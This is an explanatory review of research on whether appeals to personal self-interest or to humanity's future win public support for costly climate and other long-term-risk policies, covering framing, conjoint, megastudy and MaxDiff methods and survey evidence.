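# Self-interest or humanity's future: which appeals persuade people to accept costly measures against long-term risks

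## What the two appeals are and how their effects are measured

A long-term risk is a danger whose main harms come later, or fall mainly on other people, while prevention requires sacrifices now. Climate change is the standard case, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer one. The measures that governments propose against such dangers are often costly, meaning that they visibly take money, convenience or progress from the voters whose support governments need. Elected governments have strong reasons to follow the majority, so adoption of these measures depends a good deal on whether advocates can persuade most voters, and advocates disagree about how to do that.

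A self-interest appeal stresses what a measure does for the listener in money, health, safety or work, while an appeal to humanity's future stresses what it does for future generations or for human survival. For example, a minister could defend the same rise in fuel tax by telling drivers that their children will breathe cleaner air this year, which is a self-interest appeal, or that people in 2100 will have a liveable planet, which is an appeal to humanity's future.

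### Who gains, when, and what

The two speeches differ in who gains (the listener's own family or strangers not yet born), when they gain (this year or in 2100), and what kind of gain it is. A liveable planet is the reduced risk itself, which is the reason for the tax, whereas clean air is a co-benefit, meaning a gain from a measure other than the reduction of the risk it targets. If the clean-air speech wins more support, it may be because drivers care most about their own children, because they give little thought to anything eighty years off, or because they doubt that one country's tax can affect the climate but not that it can reduce exhaust fumes. The result alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and each would lead to a different next speech.

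It helps to place each argument on all three scales. The possible beneficiaries range from the listener, through the family, the nation and everyone now alive, to future people.

| Argument | Who gains | When | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your children will breathe cleaner air" | Family | This year | Co-benefit |
| "This will bring jobs to the country" | Nation, perhaps the listener | A few years | Co-benefit |
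| "This could kill you within ten years" | The listener | Within a decade | Reduced risk |
| "Protect your grandchildren" | Family | Decades | Reduced risk |
| "People in 2100 will have a liveable planet" | Future people | 2100 | Reduced risk |

Some appeals don't fit neatly under either self-interest or concern for humanity. "Protect your grandchildren" concerns people who may not exist yet, but a listener can respond to it out of family loyalty without caring about anyone else's grandchildren. The danger behind "This could kill you within ten years" may be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, but the appeal also works on someone with no interest in future generations. Even the clean-air argument is only loosely selfish, since it concerns the lungs of the listener's children.

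### A simple model of the listener

A small inequality makes it easier to see where each argument could act. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no study. A listener supports a measure if

p(s + a·o + b·f) + k > c

where p is the chance, as the listener sees it, that the measure works. The terms s, o and f stand for what the reduced risk is worth to the listener, to other people alive now and to future people. The listener gives the gains of living others a weight a and those of future people a weight b, both usually well below 1. The co-benefit is k and the personal cost is c.

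Suppose a measure costs 100 and has a co-benefit of 40. The reduced risk is worth 10 to the listener, 2,000 to others alive and 10,000 to future people. The listener gives the value to others alive a weight of 0.02 and the value to future people a weight of 0.005, and thinks the measure has a 50% chance of working. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × (10 + 40 + 50) + 40 = 90, which is less than the cost of 100, so the listener rejects the measure.

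| Change from the starting point | Left-hand side | Support? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | No |
| Co-benefit k rises from 40 to 60 | 110 | Yes |
| Weight on future people b rises from 0.005 to 0.01 | 115 | Yes |
| Perceived chance p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 120 | Yes |

The order of the three successful totals has no significance, because the size of each change is arbitrary. Three quite different speeches could persuade the same person: one about clean air, one about what we owe to people in 2100, and one about efficacy, the belief that a measure, or people acting together, can reduce the risk. This listener would accept the measure with k just above 50, b just above 0.007 or p just above 0.6. It would take experiments to find out which of those is easiest to bring about.

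The co-benefit is outside the bracket because the tax cleans the air whether or not it slows warming. This gives co-benefits an advantage with people who think the measure is futile. If p is 0.1, the starting total drops to 50. Doubling the weight on future people then adds only 5 instead of 25, but raising the co-benefit by 20 still adds 20. An appeal to humanity's future therefore depends on efficacy beliefs, unlike an argument about clean air.

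The model also treats its terms as independent, and they may not be. Crompton (2016) raises this worry in *Is reframing climate change a waste of time?* He works at the Common Cause Foundation, an organisation concerned with the values that public communication strengthens. He argues that public support for Britain's National Health Service would collapse if people began to ask whether they get as much out as they put in, and he predicts that the same habit of mind would weaken commitment to ambitious climate policy. Psychologists and economists call the general idea crowding out, meaning that a moral motive weakens when somebody offers a material one. In the model, a speech about clean air might raise k to 60 but lower b to 0.002. The total is then 95, and the listener still refuses, even though the speech raised k as intended. Crompton does not test his prediction, but the possibility is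 a reason to measure support for the policy itself and not just whether people noticed the co-benefit.

### Framing experiments

Framing means stressing one true consideration over another when presenting an issue or policy. Researchers also use the word more narrowly, for putting logically equivalent information in different forms, such as a tax of one euro a day or of 365 euros a year. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* calls these equivalence frames and distinguishes them from emphasis frames, which concentrate on different aspects of an issue. The speeches about clean air and about 2100 are emphasis frames. They give different reasons, so a listener can respond to one and not the other without making a logical mistake.

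In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar in politics, income and other traits, so a difference in their answers is due to the texts. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* reports two such experiments with 1,664 participants in the United States. The texts presented climate policy as a way to reduce climate risk, gain economic co-benefits, build community or improve health, and the framing made little difference to the answers.

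The comparison group determines what a study can show. Comparing a health text with a text about climate risk shows which does better, while comparing it with no text shows whether it helps at all. A message can easily do better than the alternative without helping, or help without doing better than the alternative.

Researchers often give the result in percentage points. If 40 in every 100 people support the tax after reading a neutral text and 44 in every 100 do after reading about clean air, the effect is 4 percentage points, which is also a 10 percent increase. This is a net figure, so the text could have convinced four people in every hundred and put off none, or convinced ten and put off six. The size of the effect also depends on how many people were already close to supporting the tax. In the model, a text that moves a listener from 98 to 101 produces a new supporter, and one that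 moves a listener from 60 to 90 does not. A rating scale from 1 to 7 would pick up the larger shift, but its results are in scale points, which do not translate directly into votes.

Null results are hard to interpret. The experiments on climate policy may have missed a real effect, as their report acknowledges, and other wordings, pictures or samples might have produced one. The report gives more weight to another explanation, which is that people have heard about climate change from many sides for years and already know most of the arguments, so one more paragraph changes little. This earlier exposure, called "pretreatment", should be weaker for people who know little about an issue or have no firm view of it. Most participants in framing experiments also read a single text with no reply, whereas outside the survey opponents answer each frame with one of their own.

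A further limit is that an appeal can bundle several changes. A text about the lungs of one's children this year changes all three scales at once: the beneficiary, the date and the kind of gain. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2013) point out in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* that the classical survey experiment cannot identify which components of such a treatment have influence.

### Conjoint experiments

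A conjoint experiment separates the effects of several features of a message or policy by varying them at random. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, demonstrate the method with hypothetical candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. They showed 15 tables to each of 503 Americans from an online panel. Each table compared two candidates on ten attributes, including age, occupation and climate policy, and a computer drew every value at random. Respondents chose one candidate from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

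Ten attributes allowed 233,280 different candidates, and the experiment generated only 15,090 profiles, far too few to compare one exact candidate with another. The researchers instead compared all profiles that had a given value with all profiles that had a different value of the same attribute. Since everything else varied at random, the other attributes averaged out. The result is the average marginal component effect. In slightly simplified notation, the definition in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) comes to

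AMCE = E[Ȳ(ℓ, A) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, A)]

Here ℓ is the value of interest, ℓ₀ is the baseline value, and A is the random mix of all the other attributes. Ȳ is the average probability that people choose a profile with a given value and mix, and E averages over the mixes. In the candidate experiment, presenting a candidate as straight rather than gay raised the chance that respondents chose them by about 4 percentage points.

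Some researchers prefer marginal means, which need no baseline. A marginal mean is the share of profiles with a given feature that people chose. When respondents must pick one of two profiles, the overall average is 50 percent, so a feature attracts people if its share is well above that and repels them if it is well below. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses marginal means for a conjoint in which 14,239 people each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, or 256,302 proposals in all.

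A conjoint on the fuel tax could vary the beneficiary (five values), the date (say, three) and the kind of gain (two), which makes 30 combinations. Some make no sense, since a tax cannot benefit people of the next century this year. Designers can exclude these, though Bansak and colleagues warn that this requires more care in the estimation.

They also describe other problems with interpreting conjoint estimates. An effect is always relative to the baseline value. It also depends on the mix of other attributes if the attributes interact. For example, the appeal of "future people" might be weaker in a study where most of the descriptions also promise cleaner air. Respondents fill in missing details, so a person who reads that a tax protects future generations may infer that it is high, and the estimate then reflects both the protection and the assumed tax level. But there is early evidence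 that conjoints reduce the tendency to give socially respectable answers, presumably because no single attribute stands out. That would be useful here, since few people like to tell a stranger that they don't care about future generations. In one of the few checks against real decisions, conjoint estimates came close to the results of Swiss votes on citizenship applications.

An argument's average effect can be negative even when most people like the argument. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents mildly like a clean-air argument, which raises their chance of choosing the tax by 5 points, and the other 40 strongly dislike it, which lowers theirs by 20. The average effect is minus 5 points. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, made this point in general form and criticised political scientists for reading conjoint results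 as majority preferences. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* replies that the average effect measures how a change in an attribute affects the expected vote share of a candidate or party. Both claims can be true. For a campaign that wants to add supporters, the expected share is more useful, as long as nobody describes it as what most people want.

A more basic limitation is that the conjoint varies the features of policies, so it measures which policy people prefer. It doesn't directly test which argument would persuade them to accept a policy they dislike.

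### Megastudies

Messages tested in separate experiments are hard to compare because the samples, dates and questions also differ. A megastudy deals with this by testing many messages in one large experiment, with the same control group and outcomes. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes one run with Walmart pharmacies in the United States. In the autumn of 2020, 28 teams of scientists wrote 22 different text-message treatments to encourage flu vaccination. Nearly 700,000 patients received either one of these treatments or no message, and the researchers then tracked who got the vaccine over three months. Vaccination rates were higher with each of the 22 treatments than with no message. The most successful treatment told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you".

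Duckworth and Milkman reserve the word "megastudy" for field experiments with an objectively measured outcome. Others use it more broadly. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* includes among its examples an online test of 25 brief interventions against partisan hostility, with 32,059 Americans. By this broader definition, a large survey about climate messages also qualifies, even if participants only answer questions.

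Testing many messages at once makes false positives more likely. If 22 messages all had no effect, about one would still pass the usual 5 percent significance test by luck, so researchers have to correct for the number of comparisons. The message with the largest estimated effect has usually also had some luck. Because of this "winner's curse", Duckworth and Milkman advise shrinking that estimate before anyone relies on it. They also note that the messages have tended to come from whichever teams submitted ideas, without systematically varying one feature at a time. A megastudy can therefore show that a text about health beat a text about grandchildren without showing whether the beneficiary, the date or better writing made the difference.

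Researchers can also randomise messages far more easily than laws. Duckworth and Milkman list carbon taxes among the remedies that this kind of study may never be able to test.

### MaxDiff

MaxDiff is cheaper and instead measures people's opinions of the messages. Respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling, then repeat the task with different sets. With four messages in a set, these two choices settle five of the six possible pairwise comparisons. According to JMP's software manual, *Overview of the MaxDiff Platform* (2026), the analysis is based on random utility theory, which assumes that each option has an underlying value for the person choosing. The technique is also called best-worst scaling, and *Best-Worst Scaling*, by Louviere, Flynn and Marley, traces its use on public polling questions to a 1992 paper.

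MaxDiff scores are relative. In an example from Cadwell (2013), respondents select one product feature twice as often as another, but that ratio changes if the rest of the list changes or if "very reasonable" becomes "reasonable". Because respondents have to choose something, a message can also rank first on a list where nothing persuades anyone. Sawtooth Software's *Creating a MaxDiff* recommends an anchoring question to find out whether people consider an item important in absolute terms.

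Even with anchoring, people may not know what persuades them. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007) found people's judgments of effectiveness useful for developing messages, especially when the actual effect is hard to measure, but acknowledged that these judgments might be biased. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) disputes the kind of evidence commonly used to justify relying on them. People who call a message persuasive tend to agree with it more, but this correlation cannot show which message changes more minds. Keen supporters of a fuel tax, for example, will probably rate both the clean-air text and the text about 2100 highly, while sceptics will rate both low, so ratings will correlate with support for the tax whichever text is used. A MaxDiff ranking is therefore best used as a guide to which arguments people like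 to hear, and as a shortlist for a randomised test.

### Support, intention and costly action

Whatever the design, researchers can measure an appeal's success in three ways. They can ask whether people support a tax (stated support), ask what people plan to do, such as drive less or write to a representative (intention), or observe whether people give up money, time or convenience (costly action). These measures can give very different results. In the experiments reported in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, participants favoured government action more than becoming active themselves. Those who did not think climate change was serious were overwhelmingly against personal engagement, but a considerable share of them backed government policy.

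There are sensible reasons for such a gap. One driver who leaves the car at home has almost no effect on the climate, whereas a tax changes everyone's behaviour, so p is higher for the tax. People can also easily underrate hypothetical costs. The listener in the model scores the measure at 90, so she refuses it at a cost of 100. If the same tax feels like a cost of 80 when she fills in a questionnaire, she will say she supports it but object when the price goes up.

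Surveys can still be useful for comparing messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) drew on 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If the clean-air speech wins more stated support than the speech about 2100, that is fair evidence that it would also prompt more action. The survey result doesn't show how much action, because one speech can do better on every outcome even when neither gets many people to pay.

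## How far self-interest shapes opinion on public policy

The case for self-interest appeals rests on three claims:

1. People judge a policy mainly by what they and their families will gain or lose from it.
2. Measures against long-term risks offer them few such gains.
3. A message can supply some of the missing gains by pointing to ones that are near and personal, such as cleaner air or safer jobs.

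If all of this is right, a minister who wants to raise fuel tax should talk about the listener's health and wages and say little about the year 2100. Long-term measures offer few personal gains almost by definition, and experiments can test whether messages can give people personal reasons to support them. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether people judge policies by their own gains.

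Surveys of ordinary citizens have rarely found that personal stakes affect opinions on public issues, although experiments on students' decisions about their daily lives have often found such effects. Self-interest seems an obvious influence on policy opinions because it fits so much of daily life. Few drivers, for example, would choose to pay double for the same petrol. But a driver who buys petrol gets what she pays for, whereas her single vote will almost never decide whether a petrol tax goes up. She can support a tax that would cost her a lot without making it noticeably more likely that she has to pay it, which leaves room for party loyalty, ideology and concern for others to shape her opinion.

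### Evidence from election surveys

The usual test compares people who have different stakes in the same policy. Researchers might ask, for instance, whether people without health insurance favour national insurance more than insured people do, after allowing for party and ideology. Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, examined American opinion on unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to end racial segregation. Their measures of short-term self-interest had very little effect on policy preferences or votes. Symbolic attitudes, their term for ideology, party identification and racial prejudice, had major effects. Having a personal stake in an issue also did little to make people attentive to it or informed about it.

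Over the following decades, symbolic attitudes remained much better predictors of policy opinion than indicators of self-interest. *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) found this for opinion on national health insurance and on guaranteed jobs and incomes, using American election surveys from 1972 to 2004.

In 1990 David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed a wide range of such studies. Wikisum, an archive of summaries that political science graduate students once wrote for each other, covers their review in *The limited effect of economic self-interest on the political attitudes*. According to that summary, measures of self-interest were statistically significant only about a quarter of the time, and even then the effects were usually small. Chance alone would produce significant results only one time in twenty, so self-interest probably does have some influence.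 But that influence is far smaller than one would expect if people judged policies mainly by their own gains.

The result depends partly on a strict definition. Sears and Funk counted as self-interest only short- to medium-term effects on a person's own material well-being, which leaves out long-term interests. Campaigners use the term more loosely. If a minister says that a fuel tax will protect the listener's daughter from asthma, most people would call that an appeal to self-interest, but it is doubtful that the benefit counts as a material gain for the listener. Weak results for income or employment therefore don't rule out stronger ones for family health.

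Funk later argued that self-interest and concern for society both shape opinion, and that concern for society reduces the influence of self-interest. According to Wikisum's *The dual influence of self-interest and societal interest in public opinion*, one of her reasons is that people often think of public affairs and their private lives separately, so they see little connection between what the government does and how well off they are. This suggests that campaigners could try to show people the connection.

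### When the stakes are clear

Taxes are the main exception to the pattern. In Sears and Funk's review, self-interest had significant effects when an issue had very clear and direct consequences for the individual, especially on tax policy. This may be because the cost of a tax is often easy to work out. A smoker can multiply a cigarette tax rise by the number of packs she buys, and a non-smoker knows that he will pay nothing. The personal effects of national health insurance are harder to predict, because they depend on premiums, taxes and the person's future health.

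Dennis Chong, Jack Citrin and Patricia Conley studied when self-interest matters by surveying a random sample of Americans by telephone about Social Security reform and other issues. They defined self-interest as the tangible and fairly immediate benefits of a policy to a person or their family. According to Wikisum's summary, *When self interest matters*, they argue that people respond more selfishly when they have a clear stake or have been prompted to think about their own interests. People rely more on their values when they have less at stake or have been prompted to think about society. A campaign message can provide such a prompt, so this study is the most encouraging evidence for self-interest appeals in the survey literature.

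The cost of a fuel tax is as clear to drivers as the cost of a cigarette tax is to smokers, because they see it every time they fill up. The cleaner air is harder to notice. Self-interest is therefore more likely to produce opposition to the tax than support for it, unless a message can make the cleaner air as noticeable as the price of fuel.

The effect of a prompt may also be short-lived. Sears examined surveys from the 1976 and 1980 presidential campaigns, along with earlier election surveys, and found self-interest effects mainly where the questionnaire's design had made the issues personal or political. The proposed explanation is that people were temporarily trying to appear consistent. For example, someone who has just told an interviewer about her unpaid bills may feel that her next answers should fit. Ronald Reagan's 1980 campaign, which asked voters whether they were better off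 than four years earlier, did little to create a real link between self-interest and political preferences. The effect may also be short-lived in any framing experiment where people read what a tax would do for them and give their opinion of it a minute later.

### Weeden and Kurzban's reply

In 2008, *The American Voter Revisited* reported a scholarly consensus that self-interest is "not a major determinant of issue attitudes or voting choices". Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban quote and reject this conclusion in ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*. They think researchers reached it by narrowing the definition of self-interest, declaring ordinary demographic differences impossible to interpret, and assuming that a person's interests are separate from those of their group.

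Weeden and Kurzban object to definitions of self-interest that count only money, because these leave out most of what a gay man has at stake in a law that decides whether he can marry. They therefore look at how sexual orientation, religiosity, lifestyle, education and income divide voters on issues such as marriage, immigration and redistribution, and they treat many of these divisions as signs of self-interest.

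The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees, and much of the dispute is about which other factors a fair test should hold constant. Suppose 60 percent of poor people and 40 percent of rich people favour redistribution, but the 20-point gap shrinks to 5 points among people who describe their ideology in the same way. Caplan would attribute most of the original gap to ideology. In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, he says that evidence against his view would have to show that standard controls such as ideology have small effects and that adding them shrinks the effects of self-interest by less than 25 percent. In this example, a gap of more than 15 points would have to remain.

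But poverty may be one reason people move to the left. If so, holding ideology constant removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure, and 20 is closer to the truth than 5. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the poverty or the left-wing views came first.

Campaign appeals to self-interest could fail even if Weeden and Kurzban are right that lasting interests shape opinion. A leaflet cannot change readers' income, religion or sexual orientation, only what they expect a particular measure to do for them. Kurzban also grants, in Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine's *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think*, that self-interest may not play a role in areas "distant from everyday concerns". Those areas presumably include the climate of 2100 but not the price of petrol.

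### The norm of self-interest

According to Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999), the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner argued in the 1990s that people assume self-interest is more powerful than it is. Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, proposes that Western cultures have a norm that self-interest is, and ought to be, a powerful motive. Because of this norm, people act and speak as though they care more about their material interests than they do. This seems to reinforce the belief, because people often hear others explain their choices in terms of money. Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, calls the idea that Miller identified a widely accepted "pseudo-scientific folk theory".

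Overestimating the influence of self-interest could mislead a campaign. Suppose that 50 in every 100 residents would accept a wind farm near their town without any payment, and that 58 would accept it in return for a discount on their electricity bills. A campaigner who makes this mistake might guess 25 and 60. She is nearly right about support with the discount, but she thinks the discount adds 35 points when it adds 8, and she overlooks half of the residents who would accept the wind farm without it. She would then spend her budget advertising the discount and never discover her mistake, because support would be about as high as she expected.

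Asking the residents for their reasons might not help. Someone who supports the wind farm because she worries about the climate may say that it makes financial sense, because that sounds more hard-headed. This is one more reason to be careful with MaxDiff rankings. People are also reluctant to admit indifference to future generations, which pushes their answers in the opposite direction. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on the question and on who is asking.

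Even so, the norm of self-interest may give people with a personal stake more confidence to act. Ratner and Miller argued in 2001 that supporting a cause differs from acting on it, and that people go to a meeting or sign a petition only if they have a stake in the issue, according to Wikisum's summary of *The norm of self-interest and its effects on social action*. If that is right, telling sympathisers what they personally stand to gain could help recruit volunteers even when it changes nobody's opinion of the policy.

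Self-interest may also matter more before people experience something than after. Tyler and colleagues report four studies in which people chose the procedure they expected to bring them the best material outcome, but afterwards judged it by how well they had been treated. Voters in a referendum on a new tax choose in advance, so they might give more weight to money then than after a few years of living with the tax. But the studies were about procedures, and opinion on taxes may not work the same way.

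### Beliefs about climate policy in 20 countries

The American surveys mostly compared people's circumstances. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) also asked people what effects they expected climate policies to have, including on their own households. The survey ran between March 2021 and March 2022 and covered 40,680 people in 20 countries that together produced 72 percent of global carbon dioxide emissions. Its questions focused on a ban on combustion-engine cars, a public investment programme in green infrastructure, and a carbon tax that returns the revenue to everyone in equal cash payments. In the middle-income countries, the online samples overrepresented educated people and underrepresented older and rural people, so those results are less reliable.

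Country and personal characteristics such as income, education, political leaning, car use and access to public transport again explained little of the variation in support for the three policies (17 percent). Adding people's beliefs about climate change and the policies raised the figure to about 70 percent. The researchers estimated how much each belief contributed by adding the beliefs to the statistical model in every possible order and averaging the results.

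| Belief | Share of variation in support |
|---|---|
| My own household would lose | 14.5% |
| The policies would reduce emissions | 14.0% |
| The policies would reduce pollution | 10.1% |
| Low-income earners would lose | 8.3% |
| The policies would help the economy | 4.4% |
| I worry about the consequences of climate change | 4.2% |
| I will suffer from climate change | 4.0% |

The researchers group these results into three main perceptions: whether a policy works, how it affects poorer households, and how it affects the respondent's own household. The version that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 names the same three. Effectiveness ranks first, at 24 percent, if emissions and pollution are combined. But the pollution question concerned air pollution, so respondents who agreed may have been thinking of their own health rather than the climate.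 In that case, some of pollution's 10.1 percent belongs with self-interest.

On these figures, self-interest matters much more than it did in the older research. This may be partly because the survey measured perceived losses, and two drivers with the same car and income can expect to lose very different amounts from a carbon tax. In high-income countries, 20 percent of respondents thought their own household would gain from the carbon tax, compared with 23 percent for the infrastructure programme and 15 percent for the car ban.

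Some detailed results also fit the rule that self-interest matters when stakes are clear. Frequent flyers tended to support climate action more than other people did, except when the measure was a tax on flying. Homeowners and landlords were less supportive than others of compulsory insulation, but not of other climate measures.

But support also depended on more than personal gain. In high-income countries, only 37 percent supported the carbon tax with equal cash payments to everyone. A majority supported it if the payments went to the poorest households, even though most respondents would then have received nothing. Support was around 60 percent if the money went to environmental infrastructure. It was about as high if the revenue was used to cut income taxes, so respondents also cared about their own finances.

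All of this evidence is correlational. People who expect to lose from a carbon tax may oppose it for that reason, or they may oppose it for party reasons and then readily believe it would cost them money. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for such motivated reasoning in an extra survey of 1,000 Americans, offering incentives for answers to questions about climate change and the effects of policies. The answers hardly changed, and neither did their correlation with policy support. This makes it less likely that respondents were adjusting their answers to fit their politics. But the test does little to detect people who sincerely believe whatever suits their side, since they would give the same answers with or without an incentive.

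### Explaining policies or describing the danger

The survey also contained an experiment, which gives better evidence about what changes opinion. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to watch a video on the impacts of climate change, a video on climate policies, both, or neither.

The impacts video lasted two to three minutes and described the likely effects of climate change on the viewer's own country, such as more severe heatwaves, more frequent forest fires and permanent flooding. The policies video lasted five minutes and explained the three main policies and their drawbacks. It covered, for example, how much the carbon tax would add to the price of petrol, how large the cash payment would be, and why low-income earners would on average receive more than they paid.

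The policies video significantly raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico. In those countries, support was on average 27 percent higher than in the control group. In Germany it was 55 percent higher, a gain of roughly 15 percentage points, since only about 27 in 100 Germans in the control group supported the tax. Support for the car ban rose less, and the policies video alone had a significant effect in only seven countries. Support for the infrastructure programme, which was already popular, rose least. The impacts video had small effects on support for all three policies, and these were significant in very few countries.

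Changes in belief help explain the difference. The impacts video made people more worried about climate change, but most were already worried, and it did not change what they thought the policies would do. The policies video changed beliefs about whether the policies would work and how they would affect poorer households and respondents' own households. The share who thought low-income people would gain from the carbon tax rose from 30 percent to 47 percent. The researchers also used correlations in the survey to predict how much these changes in belief would change support. The predictions closely matched the actual effects for the car ban and the infrastructure programme, but less closely for the carbon tax.

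Random assignment shows that the policies video increased support, but not which part of it did, because the same five minutes covered emissions, poorer households and the viewer's own finances. The match between predicted and actual effects suggests that these beliefs matter, but the prediction relies on the survey correlations and shares their problems. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that explaining how a policy works increases support, but much weaker evidence that appealing to self-interest does.

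The policies video raised support for closely related measures, including a plain tax on fossil fuels and a tax on flying, but not for other climate measures, such as compulsory insulation. This suggests that viewers were not simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since they would then have become keener on those other measures too.

The impacts video described dangers in the viewer's own country and did not ask anyone to care about people in 2100, so its weak effect on policy support is not evidence against appeals to humanity's future. It had a clearer effect on what people were willing to do themselves. Respondents had a chance to win $100 and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a charity that fights deforestation. Those who had seen the impacts video offered more, and were also more willing to sign a petition for climate action and adopt climate-friendly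 habits. The policies video had no such effect on these actions. A campaign that wants donations may therefore need a different message from one that wants votes for a carbon tax.

A 2022 study by Matto Mildenberger and his co-authors gives more direct evidence on household money. It covered Canada and Switzerland, whose governments were both returning carbon revenue to residents at the time. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, the study found that people in both countries underestimated their rebates. Learning the true amount had only a very small effect on support for the tax in Switzerland, and in Canada it reduced support, especially among Conservative voters. If people had withheld support because they expected to lose money, this information should have won some of them over.

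## Messages about health and economic co-benefits

Climate policies can benefit the people who bear their cost in ways other than rebates. Burning less coal, oil and gas reduces fine particles in the air, which researchers link to more than three million deaths a year, as Petrovic, Madrigano and Zaval (2014) note in *Motivating mitigation*. Supporters of climate measures also promise jobs in new industries, lower energy bills and less dependence on imported fuel.

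Co-benefits like these avoid some of the difficulties that make it hard to win support for climate policy. They come quickly, since a street with fewer cars has cleaner air the same day, while the resulting cut in carbon dioxide affects temperatures over decades. They are also local, so the people who pay for a measure are among those who gain from it. And they don't depend on other countries. If Belgium alone stopped burning petrol, the world would warm almost as much, but people in Brussels would breathe less exhaust.

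Petrovic and colleagues checked whether Americans see the two dangers this way by asking 402 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, about the effects of fossil fuels on health and the climate. Respondents generally rated the health effects as more certain, nearer in time and place, and more threatening to themselves. Conservatives were less sure than liberals of both kinds of harm, but the gap was smaller for health. Respondents also chose the most compelling reason to burn less fossil fuel. The more conservative they were, the more often they chose health over climate, except for the most conservative, who overwhelmingly chose neither.

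These answers suggested a way to reach people who care little about climate change. But as with MaxDiff rankings, the reason people prefer may not change their minds.

### Health harms and health co-benefits

The phrase "health message" covers two arguments. One is that climate change damages health, for example because hotter summers kill more elderly people. The other is that a measure improves health whatever happens to the climate, for example because fewer cars produce less exhaust. Only the second argument describes a co-benefit, because the first describes part of the danger that the measure is supposed to reduce.

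The distinction matters most for people who doubt that the measure will work. Under the model of the listener, they discount a message about hot summers, because it concerns the risk the measure is meant to reduce, but not one about exhaust. Even a driver who fears heatwaves has little reason to pay a tax that she thinks won't prevent them.

Much of the research on health messages is about the harms of climate change. *How Americans Respond to Information About Global Warming's Health Impacts* (Kotcher, Maibach and colleagues, 2018) examines reactions to information about eight kinds of damage to health. Air pollution is confusing because it can appear in arguments about either the harms of climate change or the benefits of cutting emissions. Power stations and cars emit soot along with carbon dioxide, so using them less cleans the air directly. A hotter climate can also make the air worse,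 for example through wildfire smoke.

In a British study, PH-PRU (2024), a public health research unit, found much more support for policies when the description said that people's health would be better with them than when it said that health would be worse without them. Positive wording had the same advantage when the subject was nature or children. These results support describing gains, which aren't necessarily co-benefits. They don't show that health persuades better than other subjects, or that co-benefits persuade better than the reduced risk.

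*Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health*, a research review from George Mason University's Center for Climate Change Communication, concludes that both arguments can increase support. It adds that information about harms works particularly well if the message also explains what people can do about them. This fits the model, since such an explanation should raise p.

### The first health experiments

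In 2010 Edward Maibach and co-authors published a study of how people react to an essay that presents climate change as a public health issue. According to Petrovic and colleagues, stressing the health gains from action showed more potential than stressing the damage from climate change. This was early support for co-benefits, but the study measured readers' emotional response, not their support for a policy. The long essay also mixed health and climate material, which makes it hard to say what readers were responding to.

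Teresa Myers, Maibach and others published an experiment in 2012 that compared messages presenting climate change as a problem for public health, the environment or national security. One of the researchers wrote on Skeptical Science, a website about climate science, that the health message produced more hope than the other two and reduced anger among people who tended to doubt or dismiss climate change. Readers whom the researchers classed as cautious, disengaged or dismissive were most hopeful after the health message, but those already concerned about climate change were most hopeful after the environmental one.

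The researchers valued hope because they believed it encourages people to get involved, especially if they believe action will succeed. But a reader can also feel hopeful because she thinks doctors and engineers are solving the problem, and then see less reason to pay a higher fuel tax. An increase in hope doesn't show which of these effects a message had.

Petrovic and colleagues therefore asked about support for measures and used much shorter messages. In a pilot experiment with the same 402 people, everyone read that fossil fuels are America's main source of energy. Some then read that burning them emits pollutants that harm health and will cause many deaths, while the rest read that the pollutants cause climate change, with dire environmental consequences. Concern and support for action did not differ between the two groups.

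The researchers suspected that the words "fossil fuels" had made readers of the health version think of climate politics anyway. To test this, they had 397 people read one of two versions of a statement that air pollution harms health and will cause many premature deaths. One version specified that the pollution came from burning coal, oil and natural gas. Conservatives agreed less with the version that mentioned fossil fuels, while the wording made no difference to liberals.

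A third experiment, with 794 people, repeated the comparison between health and climate without mentioning fossil fuels. Half the participants read that air pollution contains gases and particles that harm health and lead to many premature deaths. The other half read that these gases and particles contribute to climate change and harm the environment. The table shows which message produced the stronger response to each question.

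| Question | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Should air pollution be reduced? | Health | Climate |
| Do you agree with government policies to reduce it? | Health | Climate |
| Do you support vehicle efficiency standards? | Health (not significant) | Climate (not significant) |
| Do you feel personally responsible for reducing it? | Climate | Climate |
| Would you donate to a charity? | Climate (borderline) | Climate (borderline) |
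| Would you pay more for electricity? | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Petrovic and colleagues had expected the health sentence to help with conservatives and make no difference to liberals, but it did worse than the climate sentence among liberals. If a campaign can't choose its audience, losses among liberals could cancel the gains among conservatives. The differences were small, although the researchers point out that they came from changing a few words.

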